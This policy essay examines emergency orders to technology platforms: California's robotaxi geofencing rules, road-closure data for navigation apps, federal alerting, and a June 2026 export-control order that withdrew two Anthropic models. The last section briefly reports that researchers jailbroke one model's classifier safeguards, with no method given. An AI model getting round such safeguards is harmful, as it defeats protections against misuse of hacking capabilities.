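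Waymo explained in Smart Cities Dive that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but can ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The requests overwhelmed its staff. This can happen quickly. If each car in a hypothetical fleet of 500 reaches a dark light every two minutes, the fleet makes 250 crossings a minute. If one car in ten asks for help and each answer takes 30 seconds, 13 people can keep up. If every car asks, the company needs 125 people, and each car that waits for an answer blocks the cars behind it.

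Later in the blackout, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. So the company could already instruct its whole fleet, but the city had no reliable way to make it do so earlier.

Orders given on the street didn't work well either. Two days before the blackout, SFMTA (2025), the city's transportation agency, told the DMV that driverless cars often drove around officers trying to close a road. When police escorted dignitaries, they had to park a motorcycle in front of each driverless car to hold it still. Company crews had taken as long as 90 minutes to reach stuck vehicles, sometimes while several vehicles were obstructing an emergency operation.

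### What an official can order

AB 1777 calls the order an "emergency geofencing message". Any "emergency response official" may send one, according to the statute's text on FindLaw. These officials include dispatchers, peace officers and first responders, but the list is open-ended. The statute defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services.

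The official can send the message by any common means and identify the place by address, intersection, coordinates or another customary method. The message must give an initial duration, but it doesn't need a polygon, a reason or a digital signature. A dispatcher could apparently phone the company and say "Third and Market, two hours". This is quick, but the company has to guess how many blocks around the intersection to clear.

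The law also doesn't limit officials to their own city or county, or cap the size of the area. As a result, far more people can give this order than can shut down a phone network under SOP 303. A company has only two minutes, so it would have to apply the order before phoning the agency.

The law does let agencies and companies settle such details in advance. An agency that wants to send directives notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to provide whatever the two need to send and receive them. They could agree on passwords, phone numbers and a format for polygons then. The office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), the bill's author, called the geofencing "opt-in", but only agencies have that choice. The statute doesn't require this preparation before an agency sends a message, so a company would be unwise to ignore one from an agency it had never heard from.

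### Two minutes to the instruction

The statute gives the company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area," but the cars may take much longer to get out. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the regulation for fleets in public service, repeats the phrase almost word for word.

Suppose a car is 800 metres from the edge of the area when the instruction arrives. At 20 kilometres an hour, it gets out in less than three minutes. In evacuation traffic moving at 4 kilometres an hour, it needs 12 minutes, so it may not get out until 14 minutes after the official's message. The rule limits only the part of the latency sum between the finished order and the instruction to the cars, not the time the official takes to decide or the time the cars spend in traffic.

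The DMV originally proposed a stricter definition of an avoidance area, which appears crossed out in the marked-up text it published in January (California DMV, 2026). That version defined the area as a place where driverless cars may not operate until the agency that sent the message lets them return. A car that drove into the area would have broken the rule, no matter how promptly the company had acted. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the agency replaced the definition after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute.

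The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still reads like the old draft. It says any car already inside the zone "must exit," no others may enter, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A press release can't add to a regulation, but the DMV can also restrict a permit when a company's cars pose an unreasonable risk of injury. A company that sent every instruction on time could therefore still lose part of its business if its cars repeatedly failed to follow those instructions.

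Neither the statute nor the regulation requires the company to reply to a directive, so a fire captain who sends one has no right to know whether the company has passed it on, how many cars are in the area, or when the last one has left. The company should know all this, because the same regulation requires it to monitor its cars continuously. Requiring it to share the count would take little extra work and would provide the confirmation step that road closures also lack.

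### How a directive ends

A directive expires when its stated duration runs out, unless an official extends it. Lawmakers and the DMV both considered keeping directives in force until officials lifted them. An earlier version of AB 1777 would have required officials to notify the company as soon as practicable after the emergency ended, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The DMV's first draft would have kept the area closed until the agency that requested the closure cleared it.

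The DMV yielded to San Francisco's objections to that draft. SFMTA (2025) argued in June that clearing each directive would burden dispatchers and first responders, and that a road can sometimes reopen before all the crews have left.

As with road closures, a late end time is safer in a wildfire, when a captain may be too busy to extend the order. Setting the end time too late does little harm, because people who lose a taxi service for an extra hour can usually travel some other way. It is slightly awkward under the adopted text, because the area "shall remain in place" for the initial duration and the text has no provision for ending it early. In practice, though, a company would surely accept a call from the same official saying that the street was open.

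### Thirty seconds to answer, and a quarterly report

Companies must now staff an emergency line whenever their cars are on public roads and answer calls within 30 seconds, so the 53-minute wait on hold should now be illegal. Each car must also have a voice device that lets an official standing next to it reach the company just as quickly. In both cases, the person who answers must know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

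The DMV mostly relies on companies to certify, in their permit applications, that they meet the 30-second limit for answering emergency calls. SFMTA asked for monthly figures on how many calls the companies had answered within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes, but the final regulation doesn't require them. This is a serious gap because the limit matters during a blackout, when hundreds of cars need help at once and the emergency line is harder to staff than on an ordinary day.

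The companies must report immobilisations, which are stops in an active travel lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it, in person or remotely. Before 2026, the DMV learned of these only from social media and the news. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each report to include how long the car stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, whether it was on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres. Companies with fleets in public service report every quarter.

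The definition leaves out most of the long stops in December 2025. If only the 63 cars that people retrieved by hand qualify, the reports would have covered about 4% of the 1,593 long stops. A car that waits 20 minutes for a remote employee and then drives on by itself may not count, as SFMTA warned the DMV two days before the blackout. The city also objected to the word "active", which it feared would let a company decide which lanes count.

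### Restricting the permit instead

A geofencing directive covers one emergency. If the same fleet keeps causing problems, the DMV can now restrict its permit without suspending it. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the territory, exclude types of road or weather, shorten the operating hours, or require a human in the car again. With these powers, it could have ordered the 50% cut to Cruise's fleet in 2023.

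| Instrument | Who can use it | Speed | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geofencing directive | Any emergency response official | Instruction to the fleet within 2 minutes | After the stated duration, unless an official extends it |
| Instruction about one car | An official, by phone or at the car | Answer within 30 seconds | No rule |
| Ordinary permit restriction | DMV | 30 days' written notice | When the DMV is satisfied that the company has fixed the problem |
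| Immediate permit restriction | DMV, for an imminent hazard | At once | Same as above, with a hearing within 21 days if the company asks for one |

A hazard is imminent when there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury before the DMV finishes investigating. A company can contest an immediate restriction, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

The DMV used this power in November 2026, when it ordered Waymo off California's freeways but left its cars running on city streets. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Under the pre-2026 regulations, the DMV would have had to either take all of Waymo's cars off the road or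 negotiate, as it did with Cruise.

### What has happened since July 2026

The DMV adopted its regulations on April 28, 2026, but directives and the emergency phone line became mandatory on July 1, as Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms. Police can also send companies notices of noncompliance, a kind of traffic ticket with no set penalty. Under the regulation, these notices began on July 1. The hearing paper gives January 1, but that can't be right, since CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024) shows that the notices could not begin until the DMV had adopted its rules.

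Three days after the duty began, Waymo cars were part of a traffic jam during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Lurie responded by asking the state for standards covering major events as well as emergencies. The jam is not fair evidence against geofencing directives, because even if the city had notified Waymo on the first possible day, the company would have had until mid-August to set up the link. A holiday crowd is also hardly a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", though an emergency can arise inside one.

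The city published a map of its restrictions on Waymo before the weekend of Fleet Week, a naval celebration in October. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina district or north of Francisco Street near Fisherman's Wharf, and that much of the Embarcadero, the waterfront road, was off limits. Officials said they were applying lessons from July 4, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. Because the city set these restrictions in advance, the event is little evidence of whether Waymo can act on a firefighter's message within two minutes.

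No agency seems to have published an account of an emergency directive sent since July 1, or named the software it would use to send one. There may have been dozens or none. The DMV's rules don't require anyone to report them, and the immobilisation form has no question about whether the car was inside an avoidance area. San Francisco had proposed a working group to regularly discuss how well companies respond to directives. A log of when each message arrived, when the instruction went out and when the last car left would be a better way to measure those responses.

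Other officials want more safeguards. A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine companies whose cars interfere with emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). San Diego's city council called for further safeguards in September, after months of headlines about robotaxis impeding first responders (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). These demands suggest that the new rules hadn't reassured the cities, but the demands came too early to show that the rules don't work.

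### When leaving is not simple

"Leave or avoid" is a clear instruction for an empty car on an open street, but it is harder to apply when passengers are involved. Suppose a family in the invented Alder Canyon has no car and books a robotaxi to escape the fire. If a captain has just geofenced the canyon, the robotaxi must stay away, because the rule has no exception for collecting evacuees. An official could ask the company's remote staff, who must be able to move a car as an official directs, to send that one in. This might work for one family, but probably not for 50. It would be better to agree beforehand on a second kind of directive that lets empty cars enter to collect people and bars all other trips.

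Passengers inside an emergency area depend on the company too. During the blackout, a man in a stopped Waymo tried for about three minutes to reach customer support, then gave up and walked the last couple of blocks, according to Transport Topics. Near a wildfire, getting out may be more dangerous than staying in the car. The 30-second limit would not have helped him, because it covers only calls from officials. The DMV requires that passengers and the company be able to talk in a dangerous situation, but it doesn't set a time limit for answering.

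A robotaxi also can't leave as ordered if fire crosses the road below it. Driverless cars are built to end a trip they can't continue in a "minimal risk condition", which means a stable stop. Stopping is safe on a wide street, but on a canyon road with no shoulder, the stopped car could trap everyone behind it. The DMV asks companies to explain how a failing car would get clear of traffic "to the extent practicable", but getting clear may not be possible on such a road.

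The car's map can cause the same problem on roads that are physically open. SFMTA (2024) warned that a car whose map lacks some streets may be unable to take a detour and could then block people who are fleeing. The agency later described cars that drove too close to an emergency scene and then reported that they couldn't move because responders were too close to them. Officials can push for a solution through the voice device or, if the car has manual controls, drive it away themselves, but dealing with each car takes a firefighter away from the fire.

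Emergency responders also need to know that a stopped car will stay stopped. When a vehicle overturned near a freeway ramp, San Francisco firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars lined up nearby and built barriers to protect themselves and the injured. The DMV had proposed a signal visible from outside the car, but after the industry objected, it kept only an indicator inside the cabin.

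Overlapping directives are mostly manageable. If the fire department closes a street from 3:00 to 5:00 and the police close it from 4:00 to 4:30, both orders run for their full duration, so the street reopens to robotaxis at 5:00. Neighbouring areas are harder, because a car told to leave one may have no way out except through the other, which it must avoid. The sensible rule is to let the car take the safest way out of both, but neither the statute nor the regulation includes such a rule. They also don't settle what happens when an officer at the scene waves a car into an area that a dispatcher has closed.

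A network outage is probably the worst case, because a company can meet the two-minute limit even if its instruction never reaches the cars. This could happen if cell towers fail, as they did in the Camp Fire. The DMV requires companies to have a backup communications network and to describe what the car can do if the link fails, but it lets them decide what the car does. In 2024 San Francisco suggested requiring a full emergency plan for disasters, power cuts and communications failures, with tougher requirements for larger fleets. After the blackout, Fortune (2025) quoted a similar worry that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

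Companies could prepare for lost contact by giving each car a standing instruction. For example, a car that has had no contact for five minutes could stop accepting new passengers, then finish its trip if the destination is close or park off the main road if it isn't. The car would have no information about where the emergency area was, but it would be less likely to block the way out. Companies would need to test this with every car offline at once, since a plan that relies on remote staff would fail as it did in December.

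### Federal law and drones

The United States has no national equivalent of California's rule. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would create one. Supporters say it would set nationwide standards to keep driverless cars from impeding emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Existing federal law could weaken part of California's system. The legal blog Inside Global Tech argues that the required voice device may conflict with federal authority over vehicle design. The blog treats geofencing as a rule of the road, which should make geofencing directives easier to defend.

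DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, has moved in the other direction. Its software used to enforce no-fly zones and could stop a drone from taking off near a major airport. In January 2025 the company replaced those zones in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It was free to do so because it had enforced the zones by choice. DJI argued that the responsibility belongs to the pilot. The old system had also hindered authorised pilots, who had to unlock a zone before flying there.

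That argument doesn't carry over to robotaxis, which have nobody on board to heed a warning. It applies much better to navigation apps.

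## Which agencies take part and whether drivers comply

A driver can ignore a navigation app as easily as a drone pilot can dismiss DJI's warning. But a road closure can also fail before it reaches the driver, because the agency never sent it or the platform never applied it. The share of drivers that closures divert is therefore the product of three rates:

share diverted = s × p × f

Here s is the share of closures that agencies send, p is the share of those that platforms apply in time, and f is the share of drivers who use an app and follow its new route. Suppose 1,000 drivers are heading for closed roads, half in a city and half in a rural county. The rates are invented.

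| | Closures sent | Closures applied | Drivers who follow | Drivers diverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | 90% | 90% | 60% | 243 of 500 |
| Rural county | 30% | 70% | 40% | 42 of 500 |

The apps divert 285 drivers in total, or about 29%, but they divert nearly six times as many in the city as in the rural county. If every driver in the county used an app and obeyed it, the number diverted there would rise from 42 to 105. If the county instead reported closures as thoroughly as the city does, the number would rise to 126 without any driver changing their habits.

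Real figures for s are hard to find. Waze and the federal government mostly count the agencies that have signed up, but that count is a poor measure of how many closures those agencies send.

### Why counties don't report closures

Waze's partner programme started in October 2014 with 10 cities and later passed 1,000 partners, according to adobo Magazine's *Waze Launches Waze for Cities Data Hosted on Google Cloud*. Waze now reports about 3,000 partners worldwide. The United States alone has about 3,000 counties, as well as thousands of cities and towns, so most local governments can't be partners. Some partners may have joined mainly for the traffic data.

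The best account of what holds small agencies back is *Using Apps to Notify the Public of Local Road and Bridge Closures* (Deeter and Roelofs, 2024), a study commissioned by a Minnesota board that funds research on local roads. They interviewed the people behind five reporting systems in Minnesota, Oregon, Iowa, Maryland and North Dakota. Minnesota's transportation department, MnDOT, publishes state highway closures in a feed that Waze and Google use, but Deeter and Roelofs call reporting on city and county roads "inconsistent at best, if it even occurs".

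One obstacle is that a Minnesota county that wants to reach all drivers has to deal with five companies, Apple, Google, HERE, TomTom and Waze. All five accept closures by email, and the county can send one message to all of them, although Waze asks for a spreadsheet. Only Waze, HERE and TomTom had an online tool or accepted an automated feed, and each tool requires its own account or a signed partnership. Esri's newer links to four of the five companies should make this easier for counties that keep their closures in Esri's software, but many counties don't keep them in any mapping software.

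Counties that already have software for recording closures object to entering everything twice. Oregon built a tool that lets local agencies put closures on the state's map, but Multnomah County, which contains Portland and is the state's most populous county, doesn't use it because its staff already record closures in their own system. The state has considered importing those records automatically but found it complex and expensive, so the county was missing from the local feed.

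Staff also get little practice. By March 2023, Oregon's tool had 175 users in 53 organisations, who had entered about 3,000 events since 2019, or roughly four per person per year. A third of Maryland uses the state's closure tool, but few places use it routinely, and some open it only when they activate their emergency operations center, so their staff are learning the software during the emergency. Oregon's tool sends a reminder that a closure is about to expire only to the person who created it, who may be away.

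Software costs seem manageable when counties share them. Iowa's county engineers built a closure map for all 99 counties in about 700 hours for $50,000, or roughly $500 per county. Deeter and Roelofs recommend that Minnesota's local agencies use an adapted version of MnDOT's system, which would cost an estimated $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $50,000 to $75,000 a year to run. MnDOT would have to agree, and according to its *Effectively Alerting the Public About Local Road Closures* (2024), the next step was to find out whether it was willing.

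MnDOT worried that travellers would see no closures in a county that doesn't report any and conclude that its roads were open. One proposed solution was to keep local closures off the state's own website and send them only to the navigation companies. That would avoid the problem on the website but not in the apps, where an unreported closure also looks like an open road.

The draft rules for the shared system suit roadworks better than fires. Agencies would have to report closures expected to last more than four hours, and to report them within an hour of the road closing. In the Alder Canyon example, the entire process took about an hour.

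Even an agency that publishes every closure may not know whether any platform applies them. TomTom asked Iowa's engineers how to get their data, but the engineers didn't know whether TomTom had ever used it. MnDOT's feed includes detours, but nobody could say whether the apps read them. Maryland had difficulty meeting Waze's data requirements, so its system emails closures to volunteer map editors, who usually enter them by hand. The arrangement is clearer in Wyoming, where the state data exchange includes county closures and Google has agreed with the state's contractor to distribute the exchange's data through Google Maps, according to Transport Topics.

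### Authorities that have never sent an alert

Enrolment in IPAWS, the federal alert gateway, has grown quickly. The number of authorities with access rose from fewer than 100 in 2013 to 1,401 in September 2019, according to *Emergency Alerting* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It was close to 2,000 by June 2025, according to Communications Daily's *Debate Arises Over Budget Cuts Effect on Federal Emergency Alert Systems* (2025). It has since passed 2,000.

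In 2019, about two-thirds of counties couldn't send an alert themselves, although local authorities with access covered nearly 70% of the population. The counties without access therefore mostly had small populations. They could ask a state official to send an alert for them, but that takes time. There were also 430 applications waiting for approval, some since 2012.

GAO found that only 236 of 1,372 enrolled state, territorial and local authorities, about 17%, sent a wireless alert between April 2012 and October 2019, not counting tests and missing-person alerts. Of those 236, 69 sent nearly 80% of the total. Some of the authorities that sent none surely had no emergency that called for an alert, and many had enrolled only recently.

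But that can't explain all of the missing alerts. ProPublica identified at least 15 major disasters since 2016 in which officials in the worst-hit communities sent no IPAWS alert, or sent one only after the disaster had reached people. Nine of the 11 formal reviews of these disasters blamed a lack of training, planning or both. ProPublica looked for failures, so its list can't show how often officials send alerts in time.

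Kerr County, Texas, wrote IPAWS into its emergency plans in 2020. When floods killed more than 100 people in the area in July 2025, the county sent no IPAWS alert of its own. About four hours after the first National Weather Service warning, it sent a message through CodeRED, which reached only people who had signed up. The emergency coordinator later said he had thought the weather service's alerts were enough. Those alerts warned of a flood, but they can't order a campground to evacuate.

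The emergency manager of Yancey County, North Carolina, sent no alerts before Hurricane Helene, which killed 11 people in the county. An earlier alert had put him off because it also reached a neighbouring county and a city in Tennessee, and an angry colleague phoned him about it. He later said he wished he had tried harder.

Authorities can change their practices, as Sonoma County, California, did. It sent no wireless alerts during the 2017 wildfires, partly for fear of causing traffic jams, and two dozen people died. The county then expanded its emergency office from five employees to 20, wrote message templates and held exercises. In the 2020 fire season it sent 59 alerts, and nobody in the county died in that year's two major fires. Those fires moved more slowly through populated areas than the 2017 fires had, so the alerts probably account for only part of the difference.

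Large counties can also lack practice sending alerts. Multnomah County has more than 800,000 residents, but when it held its first live test in August 2025, only eight wireless alerts had gone out there since September 2020 (Multnomah County, 2025). This is the same county whose closures were missing from Oregon's local feed. It has good data and plenty of staff by rural standards, so a lack of resources isn't the only problem.

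### Waze's figures for the Los Angeles fires

For the fires of January 2025, Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports closures on about 5,000 road segments "impacting 177,500 drives". Waze also shared 195 evacuation zones, which 17,100 drivers viewed, and sent notices about 32 shelters to 2.5 million drivers. In the 2017 fires, Waze's last reported count was about 443 closed segments. The 2025 fires were much larger, so the increase doesn't show how much the channel has improved. But Waze's operation was clearly bigger, and it involved the state emergency office, the company that supplies the evacuation zones and seven local map editors.

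Waze doesn't define an affected drive. It could mean a trip whose route changed because of a closure, or one that passed near a closed street. Under the first definition, each closed segment changed the route of about 35 drives, if we count each drive once. Even then, we wouldn't know how many of those drivers took the new route, or how many would have avoided the fire anyway. Waze also says the effort reduced carbon emissions, but doesn't say by how much.

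The figures also don't show how many closures Waze missed. Nobody has published how many segments authorities closed in total, or how long each closure took to appear in the app. The 5,000 segments could be nearly all of the total or only half, and they would include any closures that appeared after the fire had passed.

The evacuation-zone figure comes to about 88 viewers per zone, compared with 2.5 million shelter notices in total, but the zone alert is meant only for drivers bound for the zone. Waze presumably knows how many of those drivers cancelled the trip. That number would measure compliance directly and be far more useful than the number of people who saw a shelter notice, most of whom probably didn't need a shelter.

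### North Carolina in two hurricanes

During Hurricane Florence in September 2018, North Carolina's transportation department tweeted on a Sunday night that Waze and other navigation apps couldn't keep up with the road closures. "It is not safe now to trust them with your life," it wrote, according to an Associated Press story carried by Claims Journal (2018). On Monday, Waze said it had worked with local governments and volunteer editors to mark more than 1,300 closed roads in the state.

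On Tuesday, NCDOT counted 1,050 closures and said the apps were still directing people onto closed or flooded roads, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina Warns of Post-Storm Waze Errors* (2018). Waze's larger count doesn't refute this, because the two lists may have covered different roads, and a long list can still be a day out of date during a flood. Sam Hind, a researcher who studies navigation technology, told the Associated Press that a flooded region is much harder to map than one collapsed bridge, because somebody has to select every impassable road and junction.

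On Wednesday, NCDOT encouraged drivers to use real-time travel apps instead of traditional GPS units, in a tweet reproduced by The New Pulse FM. North Carolina State Climate Office's *Florence After Five* also describes the apps as a recommended resource because they updated so quickly. Wednesday's advice contradicts Sunday's less than it seems to, because an app that misses some closures is still better than a device that shows none of them, and the number of closed roads was falling that week. But drivers who had seen only one of the two tweets would have either avoided the apps or relied on them, depending on which tweet they saw.

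Hurricane Helene broke the channel at its first step in September 2024. The storm closed more than 1,400 roads in western North Carolina and knocked out phones, internet and radio, according to NCDOT (2025). The department no longer knew which roads were passable and had to find out from drones, aerial photographs, police reports and thousands of inspections on the ground. In the rural-county example, this would push s close to zero even if the agency had good software and willing partners.

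WFAE's *Western NC should still be considered closed, officials say* (2024) reported that NCDOT responded by telling the public to consider all roads in the west closed except for emergency travel. This was sensible advice for people, but ordering Waze to apply the same rule would have denied routes to rescuers too.

Trucks were a problem for longer. With the interstates broken, they kept getting stuck on small mountain roads that the region needed for relief. NCDOT worked with navigation providers to warn users that their platforms weren't meant for trucks. That warning was apparently all the cooperation achieved here, and the department didn't rely on it. In *Routing for Trucks Over 30’ Due to Helene*, NCDOT told truckers not to use Google Maps, Waze or Apple Maps in the affected area.

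NCDOT also put up hundreds of electronic signs, sent warnings to devices in truck cabs, and set up checkpoints where drivers could scan a code for an approved route. Finally, it installed barriers in a winding pattern that an oversized truck couldn't get through. NCDOT doesn't say how many trucks each measure stopped, but the barriers it ended up using didn't depend on cooperation from the driver or the platform.

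NCDOT sent wireless alerts to other drivers. *NCDOT's use of HELP Alerts* (2025), a case study by INRIX, whose traffic data the alert software uses, reports that the agency issued or renewed 28 alerts in the first 16 days of October, compared with four earlier that year. Each alert lasted at most 24 hours, so staff reissued some for up to nine days. Some travellers outside the target areas received alerts and some inside didn't, partly because the storm had damaged cell towers.

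### How many drivers follow the advice

The evidence is weakest for the third rate, f. If f were 15% in the invented city, as in the baseline of the Berkeley hills simulation, the apps would divert 61 drivers instead of 243. But that baseline describes evacuees, who know the roads in their own neighbourhood and may not open an app. Commuters passing through, like those near the Skirball fire, probably use apps more often, and they are the drivers who most need to know about a closure.

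The hurricane simulation in Virginia relied on what residents said they would do. Such surveys are useful, but respondents may overestimate their willingness to leave a familiar highway for an unknown back road. Phone location records, which the platforms hold, could show what drivers did after a closure appeared on their route.

One published source does track users from a notice to a trip. *Waze Shows Emergency Managers the Way*, a blog post by the software vendor Juvare that cites Waze, reports that Waze added 379 shelters to its map during Hurricane Matthew in 2016. More than 11,500 users tapped on one, and Waze routed more than 140 people to a shelter, a little over 1% of those who tapped. Many of the others were probably just checking what was nearby, and some may have driven to a shelter without asking for directions, so the figures don't show how many people ignored the advice.

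Drivers can't comply with an alert they don't receive. After the first nationwide wireless alert test in 2018, 81% of the 2,351 respondents to a New York City survey said they had received the alert, compared with about 53% of more than 5,000 respondents to an Alaska survey. GAO didn't verify either survey, and the respondents may not be typical. Systems that residents have to sign up for reach far fewer people. Officials in two cities put their sign-up rates at 9% and 17%.

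High compliance is also dangerous when the app is wrong, because more drivers follow its bad directions. During Hurricane Florence, a 22-year-old driving from North Carolina to Florida followed his directions into high water in Lumberton, where his car stalled. "The GPS brought me here," he told the Associated Press.

### Voluntary cooperation and legal duty

One remedy would be to require everyone to take part by law, as California's two-minute rule for driverless cars suggests. Companies that carry the alert system's messages have taken part under both legal requirements and voluntary arrangements, and the voluntary arrangements worked surprisingly well.

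Mobile carriers can choose whether to transmit wireless alerts, but those that decline must tell customers at the point of sale, according to the Congressional Research Service. More than 100 carriers take part, and the industry's association says they can reach 99% of American subscribers. Broadcasters and cable operators are legally required to take part in nationwide tests. In 2018, about 76% of an estimated 26,000 did, and 96% of those reported receiving the alert, so the test is known to have reached only about 73% of the companies required to carry it.

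This comparison isn't fair, because a few large carriers serve most phone users, while the 26,000 include many tiny stations. The 99% is also a claim about capability, while the 73% comes from a test. Still, the rule for carriers seems a good model for navigation platforms. Under a similar rule, a company could refuse to apply official closures but would have to tell its users, and few companies would want to disclose that on the download page.

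A legal duty for platforms would raise p, the share of closures they apply. It would not change s, because agencies would still decide whether to send any. California's rule has the same limit, because it doesn't require fire departments to send directives. The federal law on modernising IPAWS doesn't let FEMA force local authorities to join.

In 2019 Congress ordered FEMA to create yearly training and recertification for agencies that had joined IPAWS. In August 2025 ProPublica reported that the programme still hadn't started, because the Department of Homeland Security hadn't approved the money. In a national survey, 82% of local emergency managers named lack of funding as their main barrier to adopting more technology, and more than half cited a lack of expertise or training. IPAWS is free, but the software needed to use it can cost a local government tens of thousands of dollars.

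Representative Kevin Mullin, who later introduced the federal robotaxi bill, was then drafting a bill to give FEMA $30 million a year for a decade to help authorities that send alerts. Split among 2,000 authorities, that is $15,000 each per year, which wouldn't pay for the 15 employees Sonoma added but could pay for exercises.

Money and shared software therefore look more promising for counties than a mandate. A mandate could make a county enrol, but the person on duty during the next flood might not have logged in for a year and might have forgotten the password.

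## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

Authorities issue road closures and robotaxi directives through channels set up before the emergency. In June 2026 the US government wanted two AI models withdrawn but had no such channel, so officials used the phone and then a letter.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past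 such safeguards.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) describes the order as beginning almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was talking to White House officials about something else on June 11 when he mentioned the jailbreak. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

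Most of the clock times for Friday, June 12, come from Anthropic or people close to it. Two come from service notices that IsDown copied in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Both rest on the assumption that IsDown gives its times in UTC.

| Eastern time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
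| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| About 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension |
| About 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service announces that it is cutting access too |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users lose access |

The two sides disagree about what happened that afternoon. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or asked, and that there was only the deadline. The timeline partly supports both accounts. Amodei had three calls with officials, and the letter came almost three hours after the deadline, so there was some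 negotiation. But if officials first asked for him around noon, Anthropic had little more than five hours between first contact and the order.

Anthropic then took about four hours and 40 minutes to cut off access, whereas a robotaxi company in California has two minutes to instruct its fleet. Switching off a model probably doesn't take hours, so most of the time presumably went on reading the letter, working out whether a partial shutdown was possible, and telling customers and partners. Anthropic also had to pass the order on, because other companies offer its models through their own clouds.

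The letter was clearly genuine, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and had spoken by phone with Amodei that day. The dispute was about whether his department had the authority to give the order and whether it had the facts right. Anthropic obeyed first and argued afterwards, which makes sense when the damage from a mistaken order grows with time and ignoring it carries criminal penalties.

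### Why export law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which American goods, software and technology need a licence for export. To control something new, it normally has to change its regulations, which can mean publishing a proposal and waiting for comments. BIS can avoid that wait by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company in confidence that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

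Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere, "until further notice". Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

The government had few other options. President Trump's June 2 executive order invited companies to submit their most advanced models for review before release but did not require it. No US law was written for withdrawing a model already on sale, though bills now before Congress would fill that gap. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that sanctions law would have been an even weaker legal basis, partly because it exempts "informational materials". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a critical essay, calls export control the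 "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

But export law fitted the case badly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter rests on two provisions. One lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The letter covered every foreign person, so even a Canadian programmer with no ties to military intelligence needed a licence.

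It is also unclear whether a company exports anything when its model responds to a prompt from abroad. If someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the server and only text crosses the border. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law didn't already cover it.

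The government's best answer may be that remote access can leak some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this is enough. An engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules let companies give that version to foreigners in the United States without a licence.

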